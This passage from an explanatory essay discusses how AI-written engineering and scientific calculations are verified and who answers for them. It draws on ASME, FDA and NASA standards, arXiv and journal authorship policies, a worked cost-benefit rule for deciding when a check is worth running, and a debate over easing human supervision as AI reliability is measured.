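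The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has separate standards for different fields. Its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019, reaffirmed in 2025) provides common terms and general guidance for calculations like the one for the bar. ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations* (2006) compares computed results with data for specified quantities at specified points, and counts the uncertainty in both. Measuring how far the bar sinks therefore does not validate the calculated stress at the wall, where the bar would break. For example, the stress is 48 megapascals in both the aluminium and steel bars, but many aluminium alloys fail at lower stresses than steel.

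The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) ties the amount of evidence to the risk. Lenz (2022), in a commentary on the draft with the same title, quotes the agency's complaint that submissions "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible". Companies were making such submissions before AI wrote much code.

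The FDA's guidance on the credibility of modeling and simulation doesn't cover standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A simulation of blood flow is still a physics-based model even if an AI agent wrote its code, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. The latest revision of the handbook for NASA's standard adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models (NASA, 2026).

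### Who answers for an AI's calculation

In the United States, a licensed engineer has to sign the calculations for most large structures. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbids its members to sign work that they aren't competent to judge or didn't direct. The rule predates coding agents but suits them well, since it lets engineers sign an agent's calculation only if they directed the work and can judge it. The graphene researcher could not have signed the reactor model under this rule.

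Scientific publishers have reached a similar position. In 2023, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, decided that an AI program can't be an author. The reason, quoted in infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023), is that a program cannot take responsibility for a paper or agree to the server's terms. The policy, reproduced in *ChatGPT continues to make headlines* (2023), makes each human author fully responsible for a paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

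In May 2026, arXiv added a one-year ban for authors if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written, Research Information reports. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

The ban will probably do little about silent failures. Anyone can show that a reference is invented by looking it up, but a wrong coefficient in a simulation doesn't prove carelessness, since a conscientious author could have missed it too.

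bioRxiv and medRxiv, the equivalent servers for biology and medicine, accept only verifiable human authors who belong to an organisation that can investigate allegations of misconduct. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) adds that authors who use AI must review the work and contribute to its interpretation.

Some journals also ask authors to disclose how they used AI. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) is introducing a mandatory statement that covers text, code and figures in a manuscript, but not the use of AI in research more broadly. Under Planetary Research's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, authors should publish the full scripts, prompts and model version for major results, and editors may interview authors who seem unable to explain their own work. An interview tests understanding better than a signed statement, because an editor could ask, for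 example, what 0.27 corresponds to in the derivation.

The sample statement for FOCS 2026, a computer science conference, has authors declare that they "verified the correctness and originality of all content" without describing how (quoted in Assadi 2026, *AI Policy*). Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals urgently need to require detailed statements. For a computed result, the most useful detail would be which checks the authors ran and what they found, whether or not they used AI.

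Researchers can be responsible for a result and still be unable to find its errors. *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* (Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) holds researchers responsible for the validity of their results, but warns that newcomers to a field may not know which questions to ask.

### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can run every check on every program. A simple rule is to run a check when

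(chance of an error) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Suppose a teacher wants to show a class an animation of the spring. There is a 20% chance that it is noticeably wrong, a check would find the error nine times out of ten, and a wrong animation would cost $20 worth of lesson time to put right. The check is worth

0.2 × 0.9 × $20 = $3.60

An hour with a physicist would not be worth $100 even if every such animation were wrong. Printing the energy every hundred steps is worth doing because it takes a minute of the teacher's time.

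Now suppose an agent has calculated the strength of a part that holds up a walkway. The chance of a serious error is only 2%, but a collapse would cost $5 million. An independent engineer charges $5,000 and would find four out of five errors:

0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000,000 = $80,000

The check is worth sixteen times its price. If the engineer finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 0.4%, but a second check of the same quality is still worth about $16,000. A third would then be worth about $3,300, less than it costs.

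The second check is worth that much only if it can find errors the first one missed. Refining the grid a second time adds little. If the simulation uses the wrong material, a finer grid has no chance of finding the error, so that chance multiplied by the loss is zero, however large the loss. It makes more sense to spend the money on a different kind of check, such as loading a real part until it breaks.

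All these figures are invented, and in practice the chance of an error is the hardest to know, because silent failures go unrecorded unless somebody looks for them. People will also disagree about putting a price on a life. NASA's scheme avoids both problems by leaving out the chance of an error and sorting harm into levels. The drawback is that a program's excellent record doesn't count in its favor.

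### Should supervision ease as AI gets better?

One view is that supervision should stay with qualified people. They have a reason to be careful because they can lose a licence or a job over a careless calculation, and injured people need someone they can hold to account. A qualified person can also notice that the specification is wrong, which most automatic tests can't. And if a thousand engineers all rely on the same model, the same mistake can end up in a thousand designs, whereas engineers working without it would mostly make different mistakes.

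The opposing view is that people make mistakes too, so AI work should face the same tests as human work and need less supervision as its measured reliability rises. The specialists' MOOSE reference files contained sign errors, and GPT-6 Astra found mistakes in physicists' own solutions. Companies already check a new graduate's calculations more closely than those of a colleague with a long record of good work. A misunderstanding shared by a thousand AI designs also has an advantage, because once somebody finds it, engineers know what to look for in the other 999.

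Requiring human supervision also means that some work never gets done. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. It now limits each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

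Automatic review can take over some of the checking. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* reports that researchers who tried Anthropic's Claude Science asked for a button that makes it review its own output sceptically, and that accuracy improved noticeably. But the tool still made occasional mistakes, and the researchers had to check its literature reviews carefully.

The case for easing supervision is sound in principle, but how far to ease it depends on how much reliability has been measured. With the figures for the walkway, the $5,000 check stops paying for itself once the chance of a serious error is below 1 in 800. If n calculations in a row are correct, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 800 therefore takes about 2,400 correct calculations of the same kind, all checked thoroughly enough to find silent failures, whereas MooseBench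 has 220 requests. The classroom animation doesn't need such a record.

Few engineers have 2,400 independently checked calculations either, so it would be unfair to demand them only of AI. Society accepts engineers based on exams and years of supervised work, and for dangerous structures it often requires a second engineer to check the first one's work. An AI agent could work under the same arrangement, with a qualified person checking its work.

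An AI model can build up such a record faster than an engineer can. A firm that keeps its checked calculations private can give all of them to a new model and compare the answers within days, which no firm could ask of a newly hired engineer. This speed matters because companies replace their models every few months, and one model's record doesn't automatically carry over to the next.
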